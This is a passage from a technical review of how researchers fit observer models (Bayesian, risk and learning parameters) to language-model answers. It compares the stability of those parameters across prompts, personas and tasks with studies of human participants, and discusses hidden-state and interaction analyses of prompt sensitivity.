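| Invested in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Fitted risk preference for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Fitted loss aversion | 0.516 | 0.491 | 1.028 | 1.038 |

Gender had a very large effect on the classification, a modest one on the investment and almost none on the fitted parameters. Age followed a similar pattern. Llama invested $6.51 on behalf of people in their twenties and $4.31 for those in their fifties, but Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in the parameters by age or gender. They suggest that the language models can't carry a persona's traits into a more complex economic decision.

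The task itself may be part of the reason. The prompt stated the expected payoff of each gamble and asked for a single switch from accepting to rejecting across seven sure sums. In the paper's example, the gamble pays $200 with a probability of 30% and otherwise $100. The sure sums on either side of its expected payoff of $130 are $125.99 and $141.42. Without probability weighting, a markedly cautious observer with a risk preference of 0.5 values the gamble at about $126.40, and a markedly bold one with a risk preference of 2 values it at about $137.80. Both values fall between those two sums, so the observers would accept and reject exactly the same sums and this gamble can't distinguish them. Other gambles may separate them better.

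Liu and colleagues' later tests support this suspicion. They wrote a second set of personas with explicit attitudes, such as an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrency, and an accountant who avoids risk in every decision. Llama's average risk preference was 1.208 for personas who seek risk in both gains and losses and 1.220 for those who avoid it in both, so the cautious group was slightly bolder. After further training on statements that matched each persona's attitude, Llama's loss aversion moved in the expected directions, from 0.42 to 0.16 for the risk-seekers and from 0.32 to 0.55 for the risk-avoiders. Risk preference for gains still changed by less than 0.01. The method can therefore detect some changes in loss aversion, but its nearly constant estimates of risk preference are weak evidence that personas have no effect.

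Whether gender *should* change the parameters depends on what the language model is for. Liu and colleagues treat the lack of a difference as a failure, because studies of people find that women are more cautious on average. That makes sense if the aim is to simulate a population, but even then an average difference doesn't justify labelling about 19 in 20 women as risk-averse, as Llama did. If the aim is to give financial advice, giving different recommendations to two clients who differ only in gender would be biased.

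### Instructions to take or avoid risks

An instruction about risk has a clearer intended effect than a biography. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave such instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each language model, they created 40 agents with the demographic profiles of real participants. They fitted no observer model, so their results concern the decisions themselves.

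In the main task, each agent put an item up for sale in 60 auctions. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's reserve price if that is higher. If nobody bids as much as the reserve price, the item goes unsold. A high reserve price can therefore bring in more money, but it also raises the risk of no sale. Without instructions about risk, GPT-4o set an average reserve price of 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23, on a scale from 0 to 100. Human sellers averaged 27.

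An instruction to seek risk raised the language models' reserve prices, while an instruction to avoid risk barely changed them. The models might have ignored the instruction to avoid risk, or they might have been cautious already. Feng and colleagues favour the latter explanation, and their other task supports it. In that task, agents decided how many newspapers to order before they knew the demand. By default they ordered close to the quantity that maximises expected profit, so their orders could rise or fall. They ordered more when told to seek risk and less when told to avoid it.

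If an instruction doesn't change the fitted strategy, the language model hasn't necessarily ignored it, because the model's default behaviour may already match the instruction. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to give instructions in both directions or use a task in which the default lies between the extremes.

These shifts were also consistent. Feng and colleagues repeated each condition three times and found correlations above 0.99 between the repeats, and agents within a condition made similar choices. Pooling the neutral, risk-seeking and risk-averse conditions would make the language models look erratic, even though they were more consistent than people within each condition.

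### Noise, treatment or new observer?

A researcher can usually classify a prompt change with two questions. The first is whether someone who understood both prompts and wanted to do the task well would have any reason to answer differently. If not, the change is noise. If so, the second question is whether the new text gives the same respondent different information or instructions, which makes it a treatment, or replaces the respondent with a different character, which creates a new observer.

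Suppose the original prompt is "Estimate the marker's position on the line as a number from 0 to 1." The table applies the rule to three alternatives.

| New prompt | Class | What to do in the fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Where on the line is the marker? Answer with a number from 0 to 1." | Noise | Treat it as one paraphrase among many and estimate the between-prompt variance |
| The original prompt, plus "The image is blurred, and recent markers lay between 0.3 and 0.7." | Treatment | Estimate its effect from several wordings with and without this information |
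| "You are a hurried shopper", followed by the original prompt | New observer | Give the shopper separate parameters and describe the character in several ways |

For the first prompt, any shift in the prior weight beyond sampling noise is evidence that the language model is inconsistent. For the second, the prior weight should rise if the image really is blurred and the range is correct, and an unchanged weight would suggest that the language model failed to use the information. The third has no correct value. The shopper might glance at the line and guess something near the middle, but the researcher would need data from real hurried shoppers to know how large the effect should be.

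The third classification also depends on her question. If she wants to know how far a persona can shift the prior weight fitted to a single model, the persona is a treatment and the model's trained weights are the observer. The instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer is also a treatment because it prescribes a method for the task, even though it sounds like a persona. The request to predict an opponent's move in the inspection game is a treatment too.

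She should settle this classification, like the unit of analysis, before she sees any fits.

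## Are the same parameters stable in people?

When a language model's prior weight jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 after a rewording, it looks like a defect partly because we assume that a person's prior weight would hardly change. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, warned against such assumptions and advised researchers to test how people behave before using them as a standard. Psychologists have tested fitted parameters in people and found that some are very stable, while others change from week to week or from task to task.

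### The same tasks every week

In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) followed 90 people who did seven online tasks every week for 12 weeks. In one task, participants chose between two lottery tickets. In another, they learned from rewards and punishments when to press a key and when to hold back. The researchers fitted an observer model to each task and estimated 19 parameters for each person and week.

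They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + remaining variance)

Suppose average prior weights differ between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each person's weight varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances are 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the ICC is 0.0225 ÷ 0.025 = 0.9. If practice also moved everyone's weight up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across weeks, the ICC would fall to 0.82.

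The ICC also depends on how much people differ. In a more uniform group, where the standard deviation between people is only 0.05, the same weekly variation gives an ICC of 0.5, although the people are no less stable. Fifty near-identical runs of a language model would have an ICC close to 0 even if their parameters never changed. Researchers therefore can't use ICCs alone to compare the stability of people and runs.

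By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. The ICCs of the parameters that Schurr and colleagues estimated ranged from poor to excellent.

| Parameter | Task | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lapse rate (how often a response is random) | Pressing a key or holding back | 0.45 |
| Weight on the estimated difference in value | Choosing between slot machines | 0.49 |
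| Evidence needed before answering | Judging which way dots move | 0.56 |
| Weber fraction (how fast noise grows with number) | Judging which group has more coins | 0.81 |
| Learning rate | Pressing a key or holding back | 0.90 |
| Discount rate (impatience) | Choosing between money now and later | 0.93 |
| Risk attitude | Choosing between lottery tickets | 0.95 |

Too few trials could also produce a low ICC, so Schurr and colleagues simulated people whose parameters never changed and fitted them in the same way. The ICCs for the simulated data were nearly perfect, which suggests that the real people's parameters did change. Practice affected almost all the parameters, and people's choices generally became less random over the weeks. Mood was linked to three parameters, all to do with randomness or exploration. When people were in a better mood, they chose more randomly between money now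 and money later but made fewer random responses in the key-pressing task. For most parameters, much of the variation had no identified cause.

A parameter can change and still have an excellent ICC. Risk attitude rose with practice, but its ICC was 0.95 because people differed so much from one another.

That figure also comes from a selected group. Schurr and colleagues left out 32 of the 90 people because they chose the same ticket on more than 80% of trials, and for all 32 it was the safer one. When the researchers tried to fit all 90 people at once, the software failed to reach a stable solution. Okada and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Llama runs that never left the safest location. Comparing the stability of risk attitudes in people and in a language model could therefore be misleading if the two were filtered differently.

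The choice of observer model wasn't fully stable either. In the key-pressing task, a well-established observer model described behaviour adequately in the first session but not over the full 12 weeks. Schurr and colleagues had to add learning from neutral outcomes to the model, so that people treat "no punishment" as a reward and "no reward" as a punishment.

### The same people in different tasks

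Changing the task is a harder test of a parameter's stability than repeating it. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 and analysed the 247 who met the criteria in all three learning tasks. Each person did the tasks in a single visit, so weeks of practice or changing moods can't explain the differences in their parameters between tasks.

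| Task | Feedback | Average learning rate after a reward | Average learning rate after no reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn which flower each butterfly prefers | Rewards 70% of correct and 30% of wrong guesses | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Find the box that holds a coin | Rewards 75% of correct choices, and the correct box sometimes switches | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learn which button goes with each picture | Rewards every correct answer | 0.07 | 0.03 |

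These are large differences. If someone expects a reward of 0.5 and receives 1, a learning rate of 0.77 raises the expectation to about 0.89, while a rate of 0.07 raises it to only about 0.54. The parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

Eckstein and colleagues found that people only partly kept their rank from one task to another. After allowing for age, people who learned faster from rewards with the butterflies also tended to do so with the boxes and the pictures, but these links were weak, and there was none between the boxes and the pictures. The randomness of people's choices followed the same pattern. The rate of forgetting in one task didn't predict the rate in another. People with a higher learning rate after no reward in one task may even have had a lower one in another, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

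Here too, simulations helped to rule out estimation error. Eckstein and colleagues created artificial participants with the same parameters in every task, and the analysis correctly found this agreement. Most of the human correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones.

Some of the remaining gap may arise because each task's observer model used different equations. The model for the picture task includes a separate working memory, which may account for fast learning that would appear as a higher learning rate in the butterfly task's model. Eckstein and colleagues also suggest that people adjust to each task. Learning quickly helps when the correct box can switch without warning, and reacting to a missing reward helps when it always means a wrong answer. They conclude that researchers can't measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

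This fits with the ICC of 0.90 for the learning rate in the key-pressing task, because a person's learning rate can be stable in one task and still predict little about that person in another.

### The same questions four weeks apart

Individual answers show a similar pattern. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed a survey in which 2,058 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, which left only what set each person apart, and then divided the variance of these deviations into three parts:

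- 54.8% was stable but specific to the question. Someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.
- 6.4% was a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than other people across all questions.
- 38.8% changed between the two occasions.

The stable parts add up to 61.2%, and the correlation between people's first and second deviations was 0.612. The two figures agree because the correlation between two equally noisy measurements is the share of variance they have in common, which an ICC also estimates. However, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the averages separately for each occasion, so a shift that affected everyone would not lower their figure.

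Even with the same questions, well over a third of the differences between people's answers had disappeared a month later. Parameters such as risk attitude can be more stable because each estimate combines many choices, and much of the noise in those choices cancels out. Most of the stable differences between these people were specific to particular questions. The general tendency accounted for a small share, which also matches the results on learning.

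### The same change of wording for people and language models

The evidence above does not show how people respond to a new wording. Ge and colleagues found that the order and framing of options affected people less than they affected conversational language models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested a wider range of changes in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They asked people and five open language models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. For each task, people received either the original prompt or one of nine variants.

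Li and colleagues measured the effect of a variant as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution of answers and the distribution under the original prompt. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. The table gives some of the results, with the range across the five language models.

| Change to the prompt | Task | People | Language models | Significant in people |
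| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different conjunction | Offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 | Yes |
| Labels in shuffled order | Emotion | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.25 | No |
| Typos in the labels | Offensiveness | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 | No |
| Typos in the labels | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.09 | Yes |
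| Finer or coarser set of labels | Offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.57 | Yes |
| Synonyms as labels | Emotion | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.48 | Yes |

People's answers shifted by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.22 for the language models, but the figure for people contains more sampling noise because only ten people judged each text under each prompt, while each language model gave 100 answers. Two groups of ten would differ by chance even if they read the same instructions, which is probably why a different conjunction seems to shift people's answers by 0.31. A second group given the original prompt would have shown how much of the 0.32 is sampling noise.

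The spread across prompts is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the language models, so the choice of change affected the language models much more. Even this comparison is imperfect, because this much sampling noise can hide moderate differences between variants.

Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than language models, but each of these changes had a statistically significant effect on people in one of the two tasks. Of the 18 variants, 8 significantly changed people's answers, when about one would be expected by chance. Replacing the labels had the largest effects on both people and language models. Some of that change is reasonable, because new labels give people different options to choose between.

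Each person saw only one variant per task, so the study measures how a population responds to a rewording, but not how much any one person would change. People also saw the same instructions before every text, and Li and colleagues note that some may have stopped reading them. Anyone who did would look very robust to changes in the instructions. The study also didn't fit an observer model, so it can't show whether anyone's parameters changed.

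### Who changed?

When a person's lapse rate doubled between two weeks, Schurr and colleagues could say that the person had changed. Participants are the same people in week 12 as in week 1, even if their parameters change, because each has the same body and a continuous memory. Practice effects depend on this continuity. People improve at a task because they remember doing it.

Schurr and colleagues knew which sessions came from the same person, and their fits depended on this information too. They used partial pooling across each person's weeks. When they instead treated every session as an independent draw from one large group, the ICC fell for every parameter, and most ICCs became poor.

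With a language model, the researcher knows which model weights and which prompt produced each answer. But if the prior weight is 0.1 under one prompt and 0.4 under another, she cannot determine from these facts, or from anything else about the system, whether she has measured one observer that changed or two different observers.

Even with a detailed persona, a language model reproduces little of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's. Ahn and colleagues examined predictions that GPT-4.1 mini made from a description of each person, based on earlier survey answers. The predictions captured about 10% of the stable, question-specific differences between people, compared with 58% for a person's own answer from the earlier occasion.

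People's learning rates also differ between games, so a language model's behaviour is not incoherent just because its learning rate is 0.2 in one game and 0.7 in another. People also change a lot with practice, so we should not expect a model's parameters to stay fixed as the prompt fills up with earlier trials.

The results from Schurr and Eckstein are a much weaker excuse for a parameter that shifts when someone adds a space or rewords a sentence. Their participants weren't given paraphrased instructions, so the results can't show that people's parameters would shift too. If label order affects both people and language models, as it did in the offensiveness task, researchers have a reason to vary it for both.

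To compare people and language models fairly, a researcher could give each person and each language model the same task in several wordings and fit the same observer model to the responses to each wording. The researcher could then compare how much a parameter changes across wordings, in the parameter's own units. If a typical person's prior weight had a standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings and a language model's had a standard deviation of 0.12, the language model would be more than twice as sensitive to wording, whatever the ICC of either group.

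## What does instability imply about an internal strategy?

Suppose a researcher fits the static Bayesian observer to a language model's answers and gets a prior weight of 0.2 under one prompt and 0.4 under another. The language model may have no settled way of estimating positions, but the difference could also come from noisy data, an unsuitable equation, or a system that follows a single rule with perfect consistency. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher has to work out what else each one predicts.

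### Five explanations and their tests

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling noise, or parameters that the data can't separate | Simulated observers with constant parameters vary just as much | Parameter recovery |
| A wrong observer model | Simulated answers differ from the real ones in a regular way | Generative check |
| One strategy whose settings depend on context | The parameter follows something in the prompt, such as how noisy the data sound | Prediction for held-out prompts |
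| Several strategies, selected by the prompt | Parameters, or the answers themselves, fall into separate groups | Mixture against continuous variation |
| No strategy of the supposed kind | The parameter ignores changes that should affect it, and no rule predicts it for new prompts | Held-out prompts, then internal measurements |

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. The researcher simulates observers with a prior weight of 0.3 under both prompts, using the same stimuli and number of trials as in the experiment, and fits the model to their responses. If the two fitted weights often differ by 0.2 or more, the difference found in the experiment needs no further explanation. The simulation will also show whether two parameters trade off against each other, as decisiveness and loss aversion do in choices between losses.

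Parameter recovery assumes that the observer model is right. Suppose the language model has a prior weight of 0.1 and a prior mean of 0.5 under both prompts, but sometimes answers 0.5 regardless of the marker. If it does this on 10% of trials under one prompt and 30% under the other, the fitted prior weights are 0.19 and 0.37. A generative check would reveal the mistake, because the real answers include a spike at exactly 0.5 and the simulated ones don't. Adding a lapse rate to the equation brings the fitted prior weight back to 0.1 under both prompts. Even a model that wins the model comparison needs this check, as the winning model for DeepSeek in the inspection game showed.

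The observer model in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) includes such habits. In its task, one of four cues is biased, and the player samples the cues, which return red or green, before deciding which cue is biased. The model describes an ideal Bayesian observer and several departures from it, including imperfect use of evidence, a preference for particular choices, and invalid responses. Because a habit of favouring one option has its own parameter, it is less likely to distort the parameter that describes the use of evidence.

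The researcher needs many prompts to tell one flexible strategy from several separate ones. If 40 prompts give prior weights spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, a single strategy with adjustable settings is plausible. If the weights cluster at 0.1 and 0.5 with nothing in between, the prompts may be selecting between two strategies. She can fit one group distribution with a single peak and another with two, then check which better predicts the answers under prompts she left out of the fit. However, families of similar prompts could also produce clusters, even if the underlying rule were continuous.

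For the test on held-out prompts, she looks for a relation between the prior weight and some feature of the other prompts, then uses it to predict the weight under the held-out ones. The prediction has to be more accurate than the group mean, which is the best guess without any information about a new prompt.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) gives a rule strict enough to make such predictions without any fitting. The paper is about how language models that accept images answer when a text and a picture disagree. It measures a model's preference between two answers as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The simplest observer in the paper adds the preference produced by the text alone to the preference produced by the image alone, then subtracts the model's preference without any evidence, because the sum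 counts it twice.

Suppose these three values are +2, −1 and +0.5, where positive numbers favour the text's answer. The predicted preference with both sources is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If blurring the image weakens its value to −0.2, the prediction rises to +1.3. The blurring changes the preference a lot without changing the rule. The paper then relaxes this rule to describe systematic deviations.

The last explanation is the hardest to establish. Suppose a language model favours 0.5 because it is a common number in text. This habit would appear in the fit as a prior weight, even though it reflects no expectation about the markers. A researcher could test for this by placing all the markers between 0.6 and 1. An observer that learns from recent trials should come to expect about 0.8, while a model with the habit would keep favouring 0.5. But the researcher can only rule out strategies she has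 thought of, and a better equation might still reveal one she missed.

### A fixed rule with unstable parameters

Consider a system that uses a prior weight of 0.1 if it takes the stimulus as reliable and 0.5 if it takes it as noisy. This rule never changes. One prompt refers to "a marker on a line", and the system treats the stimulus as noisy on 25% of trials. Another refers to "a marker in an old photograph", and the figure rises to 75%. The fitted prior weights are:

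first prompt: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

second prompt: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4

The prior weight has doubled because the wording changed how the system classified the stimulus.

The individual answers would show this. Suppose the prior mean is 0.5 and the noise in the answers has a standard deviation of 0.02. For a marker at 0.8, the answers form two clumps, around 0.77 and 0.65. The higher clump contains three-quarters of the answers under the first prompt and a quarter under the second. A researcher who fitted a mixture of two prior weights would get 0.1 and 0.5 under both prompts. Her original parameter was unstable because it averaged these two weights, and only their proportions changed with the prompt.

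The system might instead blend the two weights on every trial, according to how likely it is that the stimulus is noisy. Its answers to the marker at 0.8 would then form a single clump, around 0.74 under the first prompt and 0.68 under the second. A mixture would fit no better than one prior weight, so the researcher would have to rely on other prompts. The rule makes a precise prediction for them:

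prior weight = 0.1 + 0.4 × probability of "noisy"

A prompt that makes "noisy" 50% likely should therefore give a prior weight of 0.3. To use this prediction, she needs a separate measure of that probability. She could ask the language model whether the stimulus looks reliable, but its reply may not match whatever it uses to estimate a position.

If the system switches between weights, we could call this one strategy with two settings or two strategies, but the cause of the switch matters more than the label. To find the cause, the researcher can blur the picture without changing the prompt. If the system follows the rule, more answers should move to the lower clump. If the proportions stay the same however blurred the picture is, the prompt determines the weight directly, regardless of noise. The Bayesian Consistency Score of Ma and colleagues relies on similar reasoning.

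### An ideal predictor can respond oddly to prompts

The blending version resembles a system that Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied in detail in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*. They used strings of zeros and ones, for which they could calculate an ideal Bayesian observer's predictions exactly. In one of their simplest cases, every training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The prompt is a short series of flips. The ideal observer works out how likely each coin is given those flips, then averages the coins' chances of heads, weighted by those probabilities. The table shows the results for some short prompts.

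| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flips | 50% | 45% |
| 1 tail | 27% | 34% |
| 1 head | 78% | 59% |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 86% | 63% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 98% | 69% |
| 5 heads | 99.8% | 70% |

The predictor applies Bayes' rule without error every time, and its two settings, 0.2 and 0.7, never change. But someone who fitted a separate chance of heads for each prompt would get values from 34% to 70% and might call the predictor unstable.

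The best prompt for making the predictor behave like the 70% coin is all heads, rather than a series with about 70% heads, even though the 70% coin itself produces five heads in a row only 17% of the time. The prompt only has to rule out the 20% coin, the other coin in the training data, and every tail is evidence for that coin. If the training data had also included a 90% coin, five heads would have favoured the 90% coin instead. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the training data, which users of commercial language models usually don't know.

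A second experiment used slot machines. Each training example began with eight choices by a player of random skill and their outcomes, followed by 300 choices by the same player on two new machines. The opening choices showed how skilled the player was but not which of the new machines paid better. Wenliang and colleagues searched for the prompts that led to the highest winnings. In the best ones, the player tries one machine, wins nothing, then stays with the other and wins almost every time. Demonstrations by the most skilled type of player and a prompt that one of the researchers wrote by hand both did worse. Their explanation is that staying with a machine that keeps paying is strong evidence of skill in this training data.

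They also scored the prompts on two measures that psychologists use to describe play. Win-stay is how often the player repeats a choice after a reward, and lose-shift is how often the player switches after no reward. The best prompts score 1 on both. But when the search had less data, it found other prompts that led to almost the same winnings and had quite different scores. So the examples that make a system play well are a poor guide to the strategy it will use. But the scores describe the prompts, not the 300 choices that follow, so they don't show that the system's own strategy varied.

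Wenliang and colleagues describe binary strings as a drastic simplification. Their theory also leaves out the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that simply follows a request for a sequence with 70% ones. They did find odd prompts in GPT-2, a small real language model. After they trained it further on film reviews, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for predicting both positive and negative reviews. The coin experiment shows that strange reactions to prompts are compatible with a single, ideal strategy, but not that any given language model has one.

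### Equal parameters can hide different computations

A stable parameter can be misleading too. The table shows three systems that would all have a fitted prior weight of 0.3 and a prior mean of 0.5.

| What the system does | Answers to a marker at 0.8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the prior a weight of 0.3 on every trial | All near 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Uses a weight of 0.1 on half of the trials and 0.5 on the other half | Half near 0.77, half near 0.65 | 0.71 |
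| Reports the marker on 70% of trials and answers 0.5 on the rest | 70% near 0.80, 30% near 0.50 | 0.71 |

The averages also agree for every other marker, so if a language model blended under one prompt and guessed under another, its prior weight would look stable even though its strategy had changed.

Here the shape of the distribution of answers reveals the systems that produced them. *Setting up for failure* (2025) gives an example from a neural network that isn't a language model. The network learned to reproduce the beliefs of an ideal observer who hears a sound, sees a light and has to consider whether they share a source. The sound's likely positions form one cluster when the sound and light are close together, and two when they are further apart, one for a shared source and one for separate sources. Samples from the trained network formed the same clusters. Averaging the samples would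 have hidden the second cluster, and the average could have fallen between the two.

Two systems can also produce the same distribution of answers by different means, so the steadiness of reasoning models across prompts doesn't guarantee that they reach their answers the same way each time. More behavioural data from the same conditions won't show whether they do, so researchers have to change the conditions or measure something inside the language model.

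### Where prompt sensitivity arises inside language models

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning. They linked the hidden states to the output with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a straight line near one point:

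change in log probability ≈ slope × change in hidden state

The slope and the change in hidden state each have a direction as well as a size, so multiplying their sizes gives only an upper limit on how much an answer's log probability can change. For example, if the slope has a size of 0.05 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the log probability can change by at most about 1, which changes the probability by a factor of 2.7. If the hidden state moves in a direction that doesn't matter for that answer, the log probability stays the same.

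Liu and Chu tested 11 small language models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late layers. The slope fell, but the upper limit still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, which allows the answers to differ.

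This comparison is somewhat unclear because Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but they define the distance for language models without that step. If two hidden states double in length without changing direction, the distance between them also doubles.

They also tested whether the hidden states cause the difference in output. While a language model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without the intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. The intervention at three-quarters reduced a twelvefold difference in probability to roughly a twofold one.

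Some reduction was almost inevitable, because the remaining layers received the other prompt's hidden state and had fewer steps in which to diverge. The experiment confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, but does not identify which part of them matters.

They also found that in most of the language models, the prompt template explained more of the variance in the correct answer's logit than the question did. (A logit is a token's score before the software converts the scores into probabilities.) This may be less alarming than it seems, because a template that raises the logits of all tokens equally doesn't change the probabilities. In addition, at least four of the 12 templates end with the last option, without the word "Answer:" or a request to reply with a letter. This makes the next token less likely to be a letter, regardless of how well the language model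 can answer the question. By Messing's checklist, these templates differ in answer format as well as wording.

Liu and Chu don't discuss strategies, and the distance between hidden states reveals little about them. In the fixed-rule example, the hidden states should differ between the two prompts, because one suggests noisy data and the other doesn't. The researcher could build on Liu and Chu's method with a more specific experiment, in which she finds the part of the hidden state that distinguishes descriptions of noisy data from descriptions of clean data, and copies only that part from one prompt to the other. If the prior weight then changed from 0.2 to 0.4, and the language model could still report the marker's position accurately, she would have good evidence for the rule.

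### Unstable interactions behind the same answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the log-odds that a language model gives the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. They find these contributions by recording the log-odds with each combination of words hidden. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the log-odds for "beginner" are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both. The interaction between the words is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2, the part of the effect that neither word produces alone.

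In one case, a language model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions in the case studies were unstable, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. This supports the warning that the same answer can come from different computations. But the language model can choose the same option with a probability of 60% under one template and 95% under another, and because the interactions add up to the log-odds, some of them have to change in that case. A stricter test would compare only prompts that give the same probability.

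Qin and colleagues applied their measure to 50 open-weight language models, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The measure runs from 0 to 2, and the scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score corresponds to an interaction about four and a half times as strong under one template as under another. Larger language models had lower scores, as did those trained to follow instructions. Language models that use all their parameters for every token were more stable than those that use only some of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped, with the first usually making the biggest difference.

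When each call in an observer experiment replays earlier trials, those trials may have the same effect as worked examples. The first few answers may therefore be more sensitive to wording than later ones. A researcher could check this by fitting the first few answers separately.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between few words, while those between many words remained very unstable. Part of this difference may arise because an interaction between two words combines four outputs, while one between ten words combines 1,024. If every output shifted slightly and independently, the ten-word interaction would change 16 times as much as the two-word one.

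Qin and colleagues treat interactions as the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic, and point out that the interactions reproduce the output exactly for every combination of hidden words. This is true of any system, because the formula assigns one number to each combination and can therefore match any set of outputs. The calculation also uses only inputs and outputs, so it shows what the answer depends on but not the steps in between. Interactions could still help identify a strategy. If a language model follows the fixed rule, the words "old photograph" should interact with the marker's position, because they change how much the position counts.

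### Searching for a strategy instead of choosing one

Researchers who choose from a short list of equations always risk using the wrong observer model. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used software to write the equations. They studied rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer programs, using existing data from 411 people and new data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each language model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every program, for a total of 90,000 choices per model.

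The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits code to improve the code's score. It started with a program that played at random, and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes. The system fitted each new program's parameters, of which there could be at most ten, and scored the program on its simplicity and how well it predicted the choices. Wang and colleagues then took the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

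All the selected programs learn the value of moves from rewards and predict the opponent's moves. They differ mainly in what they record about the opponent.

| Player | What the selected program records | Size of the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 numbers |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 numbers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move | 9 numbers |
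| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves | 27 numbers |

Gemini and GPT-5.1 also won more often than people did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' richer records of the opponent. The exact size of those records is less certain, because the program selected for each of the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as those of its own model.

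The prompt also narrowed the search. Gemini, which wrote the candidate programs, was instructed to develop models of human behaviour as an expert in behavioural game theory. Nearly every good program includes learning from rewards, which may partly be because such an expert would try it first.

Wang and colleagues tested the programs on games that the search had not used, but not on new prompts. All the language models' games used one prompt template, which ends with an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The finding that these language models keep track of their opponents may therefore depend on that instruction. In Sohail and colleagues' experiments, a request to predict the opponent was enough to change which behavioural model won the comparison.

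The closest they came to testing a new prompt was multiplying all payoffs by ten in games played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected program gave the actual moves a typical probability of 0.462, compared with 0.491 in the original game and 0.333 for random guessing. They call this a relatively minor decline, although the program lost about 18% of its advantage over guessing. They didn't run a new search on these games, so we can't tell whether another program would have done better or whether the choices had become harder to predict.

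In another check, the programs received the real history of each game, one round at a time, and chose the next move. Their win rates were close to the real ones. This is an easier test than a full generative check, where the history is simulated too.

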